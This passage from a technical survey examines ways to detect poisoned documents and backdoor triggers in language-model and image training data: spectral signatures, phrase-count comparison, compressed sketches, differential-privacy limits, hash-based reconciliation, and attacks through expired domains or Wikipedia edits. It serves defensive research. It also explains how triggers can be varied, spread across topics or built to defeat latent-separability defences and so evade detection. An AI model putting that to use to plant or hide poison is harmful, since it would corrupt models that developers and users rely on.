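Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained the whole network in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 images and compared six established attacks with two they designed to avoid latent separation. The table shows how much of the poison each method removed.

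| Method | Six established attacks | First new attack | Second new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

The new attacks still worked 69% and 95% of the time after the network was retrained on data cleaned by SPECTRE. Two other methods based on separation removed none of the poison in either case.

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the type of attack affected detection more than the number of poisoned images. When they cut one of the established attacks from 150 images to 50, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them. The new attacks did become easier to detect as the number of poisoned images rose towards 1,000.

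When the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary between poisoned and clean images, the two groups still differed under the new attacks, though much less than under the established ones. The representations therefore contained some evidence of the poison that all four methods missed. Qi and his co-authors left open whether an attacker who controls only the training data can remove that difference completely.

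*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence needs some assumption about the data or the attack, which is consistent with Pichler and colleagues' proof. Defences that assume latent separability work against a broad range of attacks, but an attacker who knows about that assumption can violate it. The paper's own method instead assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

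### Tests on models of computer code

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) also applied spectral signatures to language models that write short descriptions of Python functions. The payload was a sentence that called a function safe. They used three kinds of trigger and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The attack always succeeded without a defence.

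They tried 28 versions of the method on each of these nine attacks. In six of the nine cases, another version worked better than the one earlier studies generally used. Against one attack with 5% poison, the usual version left the attack's success rate at 100%, while the best version reduced it to 4%.

The number of directions mattered most when there was little poison. At 1% poison, versions that used at least ten directions left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for versions that used one to three. This would make sense if ordinary variation takes up the first several directions and weak poison appears only in later ones. At 5% and 10%, versions with fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

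A defender could not choose the best version this way, though, because Le and colleagues found it by measuring how often the attack still worked, which requires the trigger. They suggest using the model's test results to guess whether there is a lot of poison, and using many directions if the results look normal.

They also tried this on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison. Using 50 directions instead of ten reduced the backdoor's success rate from 25% to 12.5% for one trigger and from 100% to 50% for another, but left it at 100% for the third. These figures are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that they come from very few test cases. In every run, more than 99.9% of the remaining training data was clean, so removing most of the poison did not reliably remove the backdoor.

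*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested the method on three models that write code. For two of them, detection improved steadily as the share of poison rose from 5% to 20%. According to the paper, the method does worse with few poisoned samples because it needs enough of them to separate them from the clean ones. Even 1% of our dataset would be a million documents, or 4,000 times as many as the attacker uses.

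### Is a spectral signature a dataset summary?

Part of the method, the covariance matrix, is a summary that a developer could publish without publishing any documents. For 4,096-dimensional representations, it contains about 8.4 million different numbers, roughly one for every 12,000 tokens in our dataset. The rest of the method is record-level inspection, because the developer has to score each document and remove those with the highest scores.

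The individual scores are stronger evidence of poisoning than the summary. In the idealised model, with the poison at 60σ, a little above the threshold, the largest eigenvalue would rise from about 1.0128σ² to 1.0136σ², or by less than 0.1%. To detect that rise, an outsider who saw only the published matrix would have to know the clean value more precisely than that, and for real text nobody does. But the matrix's top direction would still help the developer, who can score each document along it. By a standard formula, the poisoned documents would lie about 42σ from the average in that direction, while clean ones would hardly ever exceed 6σ, so the developer could easily pick out the poisoned ones.

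The representations also come from a model that has already trained on the suspect data. For a large language model, this requires one full training run, a pass through all the documents to score them, and a second training run on the cleaned data. By a common rule of thumb, the scoring pass takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total would be about 2.3 times the compute of a normal training run. A smaller model could reduce this, provided it also learned the backdoor.

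### What could replace the labels?

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, all the poisoned images were in one class, so analysing each class separately raised their share from about 0.5% of the dataset to 5% of that class. Language models are pretrained on unlabelled text, so a developer has no ready-made groups to analyse separately.

If the documents were sorted by topic and all 250 poisoned ones fell into a topic of 100,000 documents, the threshold in the idealised model would drop from 50σ to 9σ. But a trigger can occur in documents on any subject. If the attacker spread the poison evenly over 1,000 topics, no topic would contain more than one poisoned document, so the poison would leave no common direction within any topic.

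A developer could also group passages by the token that follows them and examine each group separately. That token is a kind of label for the passage, because a language model learns to predict it. With the porridge payload, the poisoned passages would fall into the groups for "porridge" and a few related words. If one of these groups contained 50,000 passages, including one from each of the 250 poisoned documents, the threshold would be about 8σ. Grouping wouldn't work for the random gibberish in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, because those tokens have nothing in common.

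It is also unclear whether poisoned records form a group without labels. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) found that poisoned images cluster when a network trains on labelled data but scatter when it learns from the images alone. Language-model pretraining also uses no supplied labels, but the payload is part of the text, so the model still has to learn the link between trigger and payload. The result for images may therefore not carry over.

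Some researchers avoid training on the suspect data. *From Theory to Practice* (2025), a study of social media posts about health, used a ready-made model to turn sentences into vectors. This takes much less compute, but such a model has never learned the backdoor, so nothing would make it give the trigger special weight. It would probably treat "purple lighthouse" like any other phrase about a building, and the developer would have much the same problem as Tran and colleagues had with raw pixels.

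## Can word and phrase counts expose a repeated trigger?

Counting phrases requires no trained model, so it doesn't matter whether any model has learned the backdoor. In a complete table of phrase counts, the poison raises the count for "purple lighthouse" from 3 to 253, but that row is hard to find without knowing the phrase.

Published tables of common phrases are too short to reveal a rare trigger. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues counted phrases in ten large datasets and kept the 10,000 most common ones of each length they studied. *The Pile* (2021) describes the 1,000 most common sequences of 13 words or symbols in its web pages, and the least common of these occurs about 20,000 times. A phrase that occurs 253 times is far too rare to appear in either list. Elazar and colleagues also built a search tool that counts any phrase a user types in, but the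 user has to know which phrase to search for. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs the complete table for the suspect dataset and another for a reference dataset, which is a trusted dataset used for comparison.

### Comparing two tables

Donoho and Kipnis (2022) developed a test for this kind of comparison in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*. They intended it for disputed authorship and disease surveillance, where a few rows among very many may have changed and nobody knows which.

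Suppose the two datasets are equally large. If nothing has changed, each occurrence of a phrase is equally likely to be in either dataset, like the result of a fair coin toss. The phrase's p-value is the chance that the tosses would split at least as unevenly as the actual counts. Counts of 40 and 60 give a p-value of about 0.06, which is unremarkable. Counts of 3 and 253 give about 5 × 10^(−71). The test calculates a p-value for every phrase and combines them with higher criticism, which checks whether more of them are small than chance would produce.

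The theory treats common and rare phrases separately, dividing them at the natural logarithm of the number of phrases, which is about 28 for a trillion phrases. If phrases typically occur far more often than that, their counts roughly follow bell curves, and the detection boundary has the same shape as the one for scores. But the strength *r* must be twice as large, because the reference counts also vary by chance. No test based on these p-values can improve on this boundary.

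Relying on a reference dataset is a bigger handicap for rare phrases. Suppose an auditor knew that a phrase should occur 0.01 times on average in a dataset of this size. Six occurrences would be enough to stand out among a trillion phrases. But a count of 0 in the reference dataset doesn't show that the true average is so low. It could easily be 1 or 2, so the auditor needs many more occurrences to be sure. Donoho and Kipnis suspect their test is not the best possible for very rare phrases.

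A single fixed trigger changes the counts of only a few phrases, and with so few changes, higher criticism is no better than looking at the smallest p-value alone. Among common phrases, higher criticism starts to do better when the number of phrases with changed counts exceeds about the fourth root of the total, which is 1,000 for a trillion phrases.

### Why 48 occurrences are enough

The p-value is smallest when a phrase occurs 0 times in the reference dataset and *m* times in the suspect one, which is like *m* coins all landing on the same side. Either side would count, so the p-value is 2 × (½)^*m*, or 2^(1−*m*).

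The auditor has to allow for the number of phrases. A dataset of 100 billion tokens contains at most 100 billion different phrases of any one length. Two such datasets therefore contain at most a trillion different phrases of one to five tokens. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 1%, the auditor should flag only p-values up to 0.01 divided by a trillion, or 10^(−14). This requires

2^(1−*m*) ≤ 10^(−14), so *m* ≥ log₂(2 × 10^14) ≈ 47.5.

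A phrase absent from the reference dataset must therefore occur at least 48 times to reach the significance threshold. A trigger that occurs 250 times has a p-value of about 10^(−75), far below that threshold.

The threshold hardly changes when both datasets grow together. If both were ten times as large, it would rise from 48 occurrences to 51. Enlarging only the reference dataset would lower it. If the reference were ten times as large, 14 occurrences would be enough, because each would have only a one in 11 chance of falling in the suspect dataset.

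A phrase that also occurs naturally must be added more times before it is flagged. The table shows approximately how many added occurrences are needed, assuming that the reference count equals the phrase's natural count.

| Natural occurrences in each dataset | Extra occurrences needed | Would 250 be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 | Yes |
| 100 | 140 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 380 | No |
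| 10,000 | 1,100 | No |
| 30,000 | 1,900 | No |

When searching a trillion phrases for an unknown trigger, the limit for 250 poisoned documents is about 400 natural occurrences, compared with around 62,500 for someone who already knows which phrase to check. But a rare trigger like "purple lighthouse" is still easy to detect if the coin-toss model is right.

### Harmless phrases that jump

The model does not fit real text, because occurrences of a phrase are not independent. People copy pages, and websites print the same notice on every page.

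Suppose a crawler reaches a hotel-booking site for the first time and collects 5,000 pages, each with the same cancellation notice. The count for every unusual phrase in the notice jumps from 0 to 5,000, although a single decision by the site's owner produced all the copies. The coin-toss model gives each of these phrases a p-value of 2^(−4,999), far lower than the trigger's, so a stricter threshold would remove the trigger from the list before the phrases from the notice.

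Elazar and colleagues found repetition on this scale in most of the datasets they studied. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open training dataset, are duplicates. In OSCAR, 1.8 million documents consist entirely of the same notice telling visitors to register before logging in. C4's makers removed exact duplicates, but the dataset still contains clusters of pages generated from a template, such as phone-lookup pages that each have a different number. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found the same kind of text in a newer collection. In the languages with the most data, the most frequent phrases came largely from hotel pages and legal notices.

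Other phrases become more common because they name new things. If the suspect crawl is a year newer than the reference, it contains the names of new products, politicians, storms and films, many of which occur thousands of times. A reference dataset from the same month would avoid most of these false alarms, but it might also contain the attacker's pages, since they are on the public web. The test would then miss the trigger, because a phrase that occurs 250 times in both datasets has a p-value of 1.

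Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, used the test on real texts and did not expect the coin-toss model to be strictly correct. His examples included the Federalist Papers, political essays from 1787 and 1788, some of disputed authorship. He ranked each disputed essay's score among the scores of essays by a known author instead of relying on the theoretical p-value. An auditor could rank a suspect dataset among clean ones in the same way, but would need at least 99 clean datasets to reach a false-alarm rate of 1%.

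Kipnis also limited this comparison to the 1,500 most common words and removed proper names and numbers. That works for identifying an author, whose habits show in common words. In an audit for poisoned samples, the same filtering would remove many false alarms, but it would also remove any rare trigger.

### How many flags would an auditor face?

*The Pile* reports that the most common 13-word sequence in its dataset occurs 11 million times and the thousandth most common about 20,000 times, so the count falls nearly in inverse proportion to the rank. If that pattern held for rarer sequences, roughly half a million would occur at least 48 times. If a tenth of those were absent from the reference dataset, the auditor would get about 50,000 flags for 13-word sequences alone, whereas the coin-toss model predicts a 99% chance of none.

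Many of these flags would overlap. A 50-word notice contains 38 sequences of 13 words, so grouping flags that occur in the same documents might leave about 1,300 notices. At five minutes each, checking them would take 108 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. But a two-word trigger would appear in the list of short phrases, where new names and events add many more flags. The one-tenth figure is also a guess, and a reference dataset from a very different source would lack far more of the sequences.

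Even so, this work is manageable compared with reading 100 million documents. Someone who looked up "purple lighthouse" and opened a few pages would see the porridge immediately.

Counting a phrase only once per website would remove many false alarms. The cancellation notice's count would drop from 5,000 to 1, while a trigger on 250 different sites would still count 250 times. But if an attacker put all the poison on one large platform, the trigger's count would also drop to 1. An auditor could treat such platforms separately, for instance by counting user accounts instead of sites.

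### Counting the trigger and the payload together

A trigger that is too common to stand out may still appear unusually often with its payload. Suppose the attacker uses the single word "lighthouse", which appears in 30,000 clean documents, and adds 250 poisoned documents that pair it with porridge. The extra 250 is far below the 1,900 in the table. But if only one document in 10,000 normally mentions porridge, we would expect about three of the 30,250 lighthouse documents to mention it, give or take two. The actual number is 253, more than 140 standard deviations above that.

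He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used this idea to filter datasets of texts labelled, for example, "positive" or "negative". For each word, they compared how often texts containing it had a given label with how often all texts in the dataset did. They divided the difference by the amount it would typically vary by chance, then deleted texts containing the words with the most extreme scores. The filter doesn't need a trained model or a reference dataset.

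They tested the filter on four datasets in which 20% of the training texts were poisoned. When the trigger was a set of inserted words or an inserted sentence, the filter caught every poisoned text in all four. A version of spectral signatures missed 51% to 77% of them. The filter also deleted 0% to 25% of the clean texts in these tests, because some ordinary words are also strongly linked to a label.

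Web text has no labels, so an auditor would have to count pairs of words. Ordinary pairs, such as "lighthouse" and "keeper" or "porridge" and "oats", also occur together far more often than chance predicts. Comparing the pair counts with a reference dataset would remove most of these, and the row for "lighthouse" and "porridge" would again show about 3 against 253. But the table would be much larger. A document with 500 different words contains about 125,000 pairs, while a document of 1,000 tokens contains about 5,000 phrases of up to five tokens.

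### Tests on poisoned language models

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) tested word counts on a small language model that classifies film reviews. They added the word "Seriously" to 5% of the positive training reviews and left the labels correct. The backdoored model classified 94% of negative test reviews containing the trigger as positive, compared with 7% for a model trained on clean data.

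The defence first scored each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in positive reviews to its frequency in negative ones. The trigger scored highest at 2.71, but the next word was close at 2.34. Raghuram and colleagues then inserted each of the top words into negative training reviews and checked how often the model changed its answer. This separated the trigger much more clearly, because it changed far more answers than any other candidate.

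This second step could also help with a long list of phrases from a pretraining dataset. Testing 50,000 candidates on 100 ordinary prompts each would take five million short model runs, which a developer could automate. But the developer would still have to recognise the change in the model's output, and a slightly more favourable opinion of one company is harder to notice than an unexpected passage about porridge.

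The defence worked less well when there was very little poison. An attacker who also changes the labels needs far fewer poisoned reviews. In one experiment with only 20 of them, or 0.2%, the attack succeeded every time. To catch such attacks, Raghuram and colleagues had to lower the score threshold and test more candidates. Twenty occurrences would also be too few for the comparison of two large tables, which needed 48.

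All these experiments used labelled datasets with a much larger share of poison than 250 documents in 100 million. *Gaperon* (2025) provides material for a more realistic test. Its developers put harmless triggers into the pretraining data of a family of open models, so that the models switch to French or German when one appears. They released the models for research on detection. An auditor could check a list of suspicious phrases against the known triggers.

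### Triggers that vary

Phrase counts depend on repetition, but a backdoor can work without the exact words used in training. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with the trigger "Give your honest opinion." On one set of film reviews, the backdoor still worked between 96% and nearly 100% of the time when they replaced "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid". When attacks also used synonyms in training, they had to loosen their threshold. If 250 poisoned documents used ten versions of a phrase equally often, each version would occur only 25 times, short of 48.

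*AdvBDGen* (2024) compared the highest phrase count in poisoned prompts with that in clean ones. The counts differed greatly when the trigger was a long fixed sentence, but not when it varied from prompt to prompt. The comparison also assumed that the defender had already found prompts on which the model misbehaved, which is a large advantage.

The more successful trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments with command-line agents also varied. It was a family of file paths that all contained one company's name, and it worked even with paths that had not appeared in the poison. Word and phrase counts may miss such a trigger, because no single path has to appear often and the company's name is common in clean text. However, the payload always contained the same web address. If that address appeared on no clean page, 250 poisoned documents would raise its count from 0 to 250, making it as easy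 to detect as a fixed trigger. An auditor should therefore count payloads as well as triggers. Counting payloads wouldn't work for Souly and colleagues' gibberish, which was different in every document, so that only the trigger repeated.

A trigger can also be a style, such as a particular sentence structure with no fixed words. When He and colleagues tested such a trigger, their word filter still caught about 99% of the poison in three datasets, probably because sentences with that structure shared certain words, but it missed 26% in a collection of news articles. Counting grammatical patterns instead reduced the missed share to 8%. Combining the two filters reduced it to 7% but deleted 32% of the clean articles.

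A date-based trigger causes a similar problem. Suppose the backdoor activates on any date in 2031. If the attacker's 250 documents use dates spread across the year, most dates occur once or not at all. The number "2031" occurs in all 250 documents, but also in many clean documents about bonds, leases and climate targets. A row for "full dates in 2031" might show the excess, but the auditor would have to think of adding it. If the trigger is a whole topic, such as gardening, even a row for that topic would not help, because 250 extra documents are too few to notice among hundreds of thousands.

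Some of the poison already on the web may not have a trigger. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that people use against AI companies' crawlers, and found 564 different documents in Common Crawl from three sites running such tools. One of the tools, Poison Fountain, serves text and code that looks normal but contains deliberate errors. Two thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% for real code. Errors of many different kinds need not share a phrase, so even a complete table of word and phrase counts might have no row where they accumulate.

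## How much must a summary keep, or know in advance, to notice a few changed records?

An auditor who wants a summary smaller than a complete table of phrase counts can read only part of the dataset, store the counts less exactly, or use prior knowledge, such as a trusted copy. We can calculate what each option would require to detect 250 poisoned documents in 100 million.

### Reading a random sample

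Suppose an auditor reads a randomly chosen share *s* of the dataset. The chance of missing one particular poisoned document is 1 − *s*, so the chance of missing all *k* of them is

(1 − *s*)^*k* ≈ e^(−*sk*).

For a 95% chance of sampling at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which happens when *s* is about 3/*k*. With *k* = 250, that is 1.2% of the dataset, the 1.2 million documents mentioned earlier. The share depends only on *k*, so an auditor would have to read 120 million documents in a dataset of 10 billion.

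One person reading a document a minute, eight hours a day, would need nearly seven years to read 1.2 million documents. A language model could read them much faster, since they contain only 1.2 billion tokens. But about three of the documents would be poisoned, and a model that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would produce 1,200 false alarms.

This assumes that the reader recognises every poisoned document on sight. If only one in ten looked odd, the dataset would contain 25 recognisable ones, and the sample would have to grow to about 11 million documents. If none looked odd and only a repeated phrase revealed them, sampling would save little, because comparing two phrase tables takes nearly 50 occurrences to detect an unknown trigger. The sample would then have to contain about a fifth of the dataset.

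On the other hand, an auditor who happens to find even one of the 250 pages about a purple lighthouse and porridge can search the whole dataset for the phrase and find the other 249.

### Compressed counts

A program can also read everything but store the counts in less space. Cormode and Muthukrishnan introduced the Count-Min sketch, a widely used way to do this, in *An Improved Data Stream Summary*. The sketch consists of several rows of counters. In each row, a hash function (a fixed rule that scatters phrases as if at random) assigns every phrase to one counter. Each time a phrase occurs, the program adds one to its counter in every row.

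Many phrases share each counter, so a counter can be too high but never too low. To look up "purple lighthouse", the program reads the phrase's counter in each row and takes the lowest value, because other phrases have added the least to it.

The number of counters needed follows from a short calculation. If a dataset contains *N* phrase occurrences and a row has *w* counters, other phrases add about *N*/*w* to each counter on average. The chance that they add more than e ≈ 2.718 times this average is at most 1/e, or 37%. So if the auditor can accept an overcount of *T*, each row needs

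*w* = e*N*/*T* counters.

Each extra row multiplies the chance that every row is wrong by another 1/e.

The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens, so it contained about 260 billion phrases of any given length, counting repeats. To distinguish a phrase that occurs 250 times from one that never occurs, an auditor might accept an overcount of up to 125. Each row then needs about 5.7 billion four-byte counters, or 23 gigabytes. With the same limit, our example dataset of 100 billion tokens needs 2.2 billion counters per row.

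With five rows, the chance of a larger overcount for any one phrase is below 1%. That is enough to check a phrase the auditor already suspects. But an auditor searching for an unknown trigger has to consider up to 260 billion phrases, and at that error rate well over a billion could look too common. To expect fewer than one such error, the auditor would need 27 rows, or 153 billion counters in total, more than half the number of tokens in the dataset. The guarantee is conservative, and a real sketch would probably do better.

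Another method, by the computer scientists Jayadev Misra and David Gries, finds common phrases without a list of candidates. With room for *K* phrases and their counts, it always keeps every phrase that occurs more than *N*/*K* times among *N*. To guarantee keeping a phrase that occurs 250 times among 260 billion, it needs room for just over a billion phrases.

Some of this growth is unavoidable. Our dataset has room for about 200 million different two-token phrases that occur 250 times each. If each of 200 million candidate phrases either occurs 250 times or is absent, there are 2^200,000,000 possible combinations. A summary that always shows which phrases are present must be different for each combination, so it needs at least 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. That is far smaller than a Count-Min sketch, but if the dataset grows tenfold and the attacker still needs only 250 documents,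 this minimum grows tenfold too.

The minimum applies to a summary that must work for every phrase. Someone who knew the trigger before counting would need a single counter.

### Summaries that protect privacy

A publisher may make a summary less informative to protect the people whose data it describes. *Differential privacy* is a strict way to do this. It requires the procedure that produces the summary to include randomness, usually added noise, so that no single record has much influence on the result.

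Let M(D) be the random summary of a dataset D. The procedure M is differentially private with parameter *a* if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set *R* of possible summaries,

P[M(D′) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^*a* · P[M(D) ∈ *R*].

The literature usually calls this parameter ε, which here already stands for the contamination fraction. A smaller *a* means more privacy.

This definition limits how accurate a poison detector can be. Let *R* be the set of summaries that would make a reader raise the alarm. If D is clean and D′ contains one poisoned record, the left side is the detector's true-positive rate and the right side is e^*a* times its false-positive rate. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) states the rule in this form for datasets that describe networks. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) says in words that any test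 for the presence of one record must have either many false positives or many misses.

For 250 poisoned records, imagine replacing the clean documents one at a time. Each replacement can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most e^*a*, so after *k* replacements

true-positive rate ≤ e^(*ka*) × false-positive rate.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the same chain of single replacements to limit how much an attacker can gain by poisoning a model. The protection against poisoning and the obstacle to detection both weaken as *k* grows. The table gives the limits for 250 records.

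| Privacy parameter *a* | Largest possible ratio, e^(250*a*) | Highest possible detection rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.03 | 5.1% |
| 0.001 | 1.28 | 6.4% |
| 0.01 | 12.2 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 72 billion | Practically 100% |
| 1 | About 4 × 10^108 | Practically 100% |

At *a* = 0.001, no reader of the summary can do much better than guessing, whatever the poison looks like and however much computing power they have. At *a* = 1, which is closer to what publishers choose in practice, the bound on the detection rate is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. A common weaker version of differential privacy also allows a small extra probability δ at each step. Over 250 steps at *a* = 0.001, this adds about 284δ to the highest possible detection rate.

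An empty bound doesn't mean that detection is easy. Suppose a publisher releases the number of documents that contain "purple lighthouse". One document changes this count by at most 1, and a standard method protects the count by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/*a*. At *a* = 1, the noise would be about 1.4, so a poisoned count of 253 would still be easy to tell from a clean count of 3. At *a* = 0.001, the noise would be about 1,400 and would hide the difference.

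A table of phrase counts needs much more noise per row than a single count does. Replacing one 1,000-token document can change about 10,000 rows, since about 5,000 phrases disappear and 5,000 new ones appear. The simplest way to protect the table is to make the noise in every row 10,000 times as large. Even at *a* = 1, that much noise would hide an increase of 250 in a row. More refined methods add less noise, but an auditor can't expect a private phrase table to be as informative as a single private count.

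Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, call differential privacy "inherently incapable" of identifying unusual records accurately. Adding one record to an empty region of the data creates an anomaly, and deleting that record removes it. A private procedure for detecting the anomaly must therefore be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^*a*) in one of the two cases. At *a* = 1 that is 27%. They note that the conflict eases when the datasets differ in more than one record. By the same argument, the minimum error probability for a difference of 250 records is 1/(1 + e^(250*a*)), which is 44% at *a* = 0.001 and practically zero at *a* = 1.

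Their alternative, called sensitive privacy, gives full protection only to records that are normal or would become normal after a small change to the dataset. Unusual records get less protection, so a procedure can identify them more accurately. But in their main example, a record counts as unusual only if few others are close to it, so with a limit of 100 neighbours, 250 nearly identical poisoned documents would all count as normal and receive full protection.

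The publisher also has to know which records are normal. *DPOAD* (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies data owners who don't yet know this and want an outside company to find the anomalies. The company first estimates the overall distribution from heavily protected excerpts. The owner then uses this estimate to adjust the noise to the records that are probably normal. This improved detection substantially in most tests, but on parking data the gain ranged from nothing to 100%.

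Differential privacy can even help a developer who has the original documents to find unusual records. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) trains a model with differential privacy, which makes it harder for the model to learn from a few unusual records. The model then predicts those records badly, and a developer who scores every record can spot them by their large errors. The privacy bound doesn't prevent this because it limits people who see only the protected summary, whereas this developer scores the original records without privacy protection.

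### Comparing with a trusted copy

If someone has a trusted copy of the same dataset, the summary can be much smaller because it only has to describe the differences between the two versions. Listing which 250 of 100 million documents have changed takes about 630 bytes in the most compact form, and listing 250 of 10 billion takes about 830.

A cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint described earlier, is smaller still at 32 bytes, but it can't show where the change is.

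A *Merkle tree* can locate the change. A program hashes each document, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash is left at the top. For 100 million documents, this takes 27 rounds. To compare two datasets, an auditor starts at the top and follows only the branches whose hashes differ. Finding one changed document requires looking at 54 hashes, and finding 250 requires looking at most at about 10,000, or 320 kilobytes. The trusted party has to keep or recompute the whole tree, which has about 200 million hashes. The documents must also be in the same order, because inserting one near the beginning would shift all the later ones and change almost every branch.

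*Set reconciliation* ignores the order. Its usual tool has the clumsy name *invertible Bloom lookup table*, and works as follows.

1. Compute a hash for each document and use it to assign the document to, say, three cells in a small table.
2. In each of those cells, add one to a count and mix the document's hash into a running total. The mixing operation, XOR, has the useful property that doing it twice cancels out. Each cell also has a checksum for catching errors.
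3. Subtract the trusted dataset's table from the suspect one, cell by cell. Every document that is in both datasets disappears.
4. Look for cells that now contain exactly one document. Their running total is that document's hash. A count of 1 means the document is only in the suspect dataset, and −1 means it is only in the trusted one.
5. Remove each recovered document from its other cells. This leaves more cells with only one document, so repeat until the table is empty.

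*Rateless Bloom Filters* (2025) illustrates this with one set containing the numbers 1 to 100,001 and another containing 3 to 100,003. The 99,999 shared numbers cancel, and only 1, 2, 100,002 and 100,003 are left to recover.

*Robust Set Reconciliation via Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2018) explains that the number of cells needed is proportional to the number of differences, regardless of the sets' size. Replacing 250 clean documents with poisoned ones creates 500 differences. About 1,000 cells should be plenty, or 44 kilobytes at 44 bytes each. The dataset's maker could publish this table next to the download link. Anyone with a suspect copy could then compute their own table, subtract the published one and get the hashes of all 250 poisoned documents.

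The table has to be large enough for the actual number of differences, or recovery can't finish. *Practical Rateless Set Reconciliation* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need this number in advance. One side keeps sending cells until the other has recovered every difference. A related technique, sparse recovery, finds the changes in long lists of numbers when only a few entries have changed.

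The next table compares what each method needs in order to detect 250 poisoned documents. Every method except random reading also requires a program to process the whole dataset once.

| Method | 100 million documents | 10 billion documents | What the auditor needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading | 1.2 million documents | 120 million documents | An idea of what poison looks like |
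| Count-Min sketch | 2.2 billion counters per row | 220 billion counters per row | A phrase to look up |
| Hash of the dataset | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | The trusted copy's hash |
| Merkle tree | 320 kilobytes of hashes to compare | 430 kilobytes of hashes to compare | The trusted copy's tree |
| Set reconciliation | 44 kilobytes | 44 kilobytes | The trusted copy's table |

Some fingerprints are less sensitive. *Datasig*, a tool the security company Trail of Bits released in 2025, produces fingerprints that show how similar two datasets are. It applies 400 hash functions to every record and keeps only the smallest value each function produces across the dataset. The share of these 400 values that two datasets have in common estimates their overlap, with an error of up to about 5%. This helps users recognise a dataset that someone has cut down or merged with another. But if an attacker replaces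 250 of 100 million documents, the overlap is still 99.9995%, and there is a 99.8% chance that all 400 values stay the same.

An exact match proves only that two copies are the same. If the trusted copy already contained the purple lighthouse pages, the hashes would match and the reconciled table would be empty. If a newer crawl had replaced 10 million pages for harmless reasons, the method would list all 10 million along with the poison. The auditor would have a tenth as many pages to search, but the poisoned ones would still be hard to find because they would make up only about one in 40,000.

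### Pages that change after listing

Both problems are common on the web. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the makers can't store or legally distribute the images. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the images, perhaps years later, and may get something different from what the makers saw.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten of these datasets and found that some of the listed sites no longer had an owner, so anyone could have bought their addresses and put up new images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, 40 times the poisoned share in our example. The researchers bought a few of the addresses and logged the requests for images without returning any. They counted more than 800 downloads that an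 attacker could have poisoned.

To test whether so few images would matter, they poisoned a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack changed how the model classified a chosen image 60% of the time. Our example has the same poisoned share but a quarter as many poisoned records.

Hashes solve this problem in principle. If the list includes a hash of each original image, a download program can discard every image that no longer matches. The makers of six datasets added such hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The hashes also protect against an attacker who changes a single image, which no statistical test could detect.

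Rejecting every image whose hash has changed also discards a lot of harmless data. The researchers downloaded a 2018 dataset again in 2023 and compared the images with the originals. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, perhaps often because a website had resized or recompressed them. A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

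Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out this attack. In LAION-400M, they found 175 million images that had changed within about five months of the dataset's release. They checked a few thousand of the affected websites, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious. In a smaller dataset, one address showed the pattern they were looking for, but its new owner was only displaying advertisements. Comparing a dataset with the original can identify every changed image, but when almost half the dataset has changed, someone still has to work out which changes are harmful.

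### Trusted websites that contain strangers' text

Developers usually train on official snapshots of Wikipedia instead of the live pages. Everyone gets the same copy, but that copy may already contain malicious text. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on each page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, and into about 1% to 25% of articles in other languages, depending on the language. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

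Every download of such a snapshot would match its hash, so delaying the snapshot works better here than hashing it. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, it would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes, according to the same study.

Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl, which collects pages from across the web, has no trusted "golden" snapshot to wait for and no editors who could reject a malicious change. They suggest public logs of what each dataset contains, so that nobody can secretly give different versions to different people. These logs, too, would prove only that everyone has the same data.

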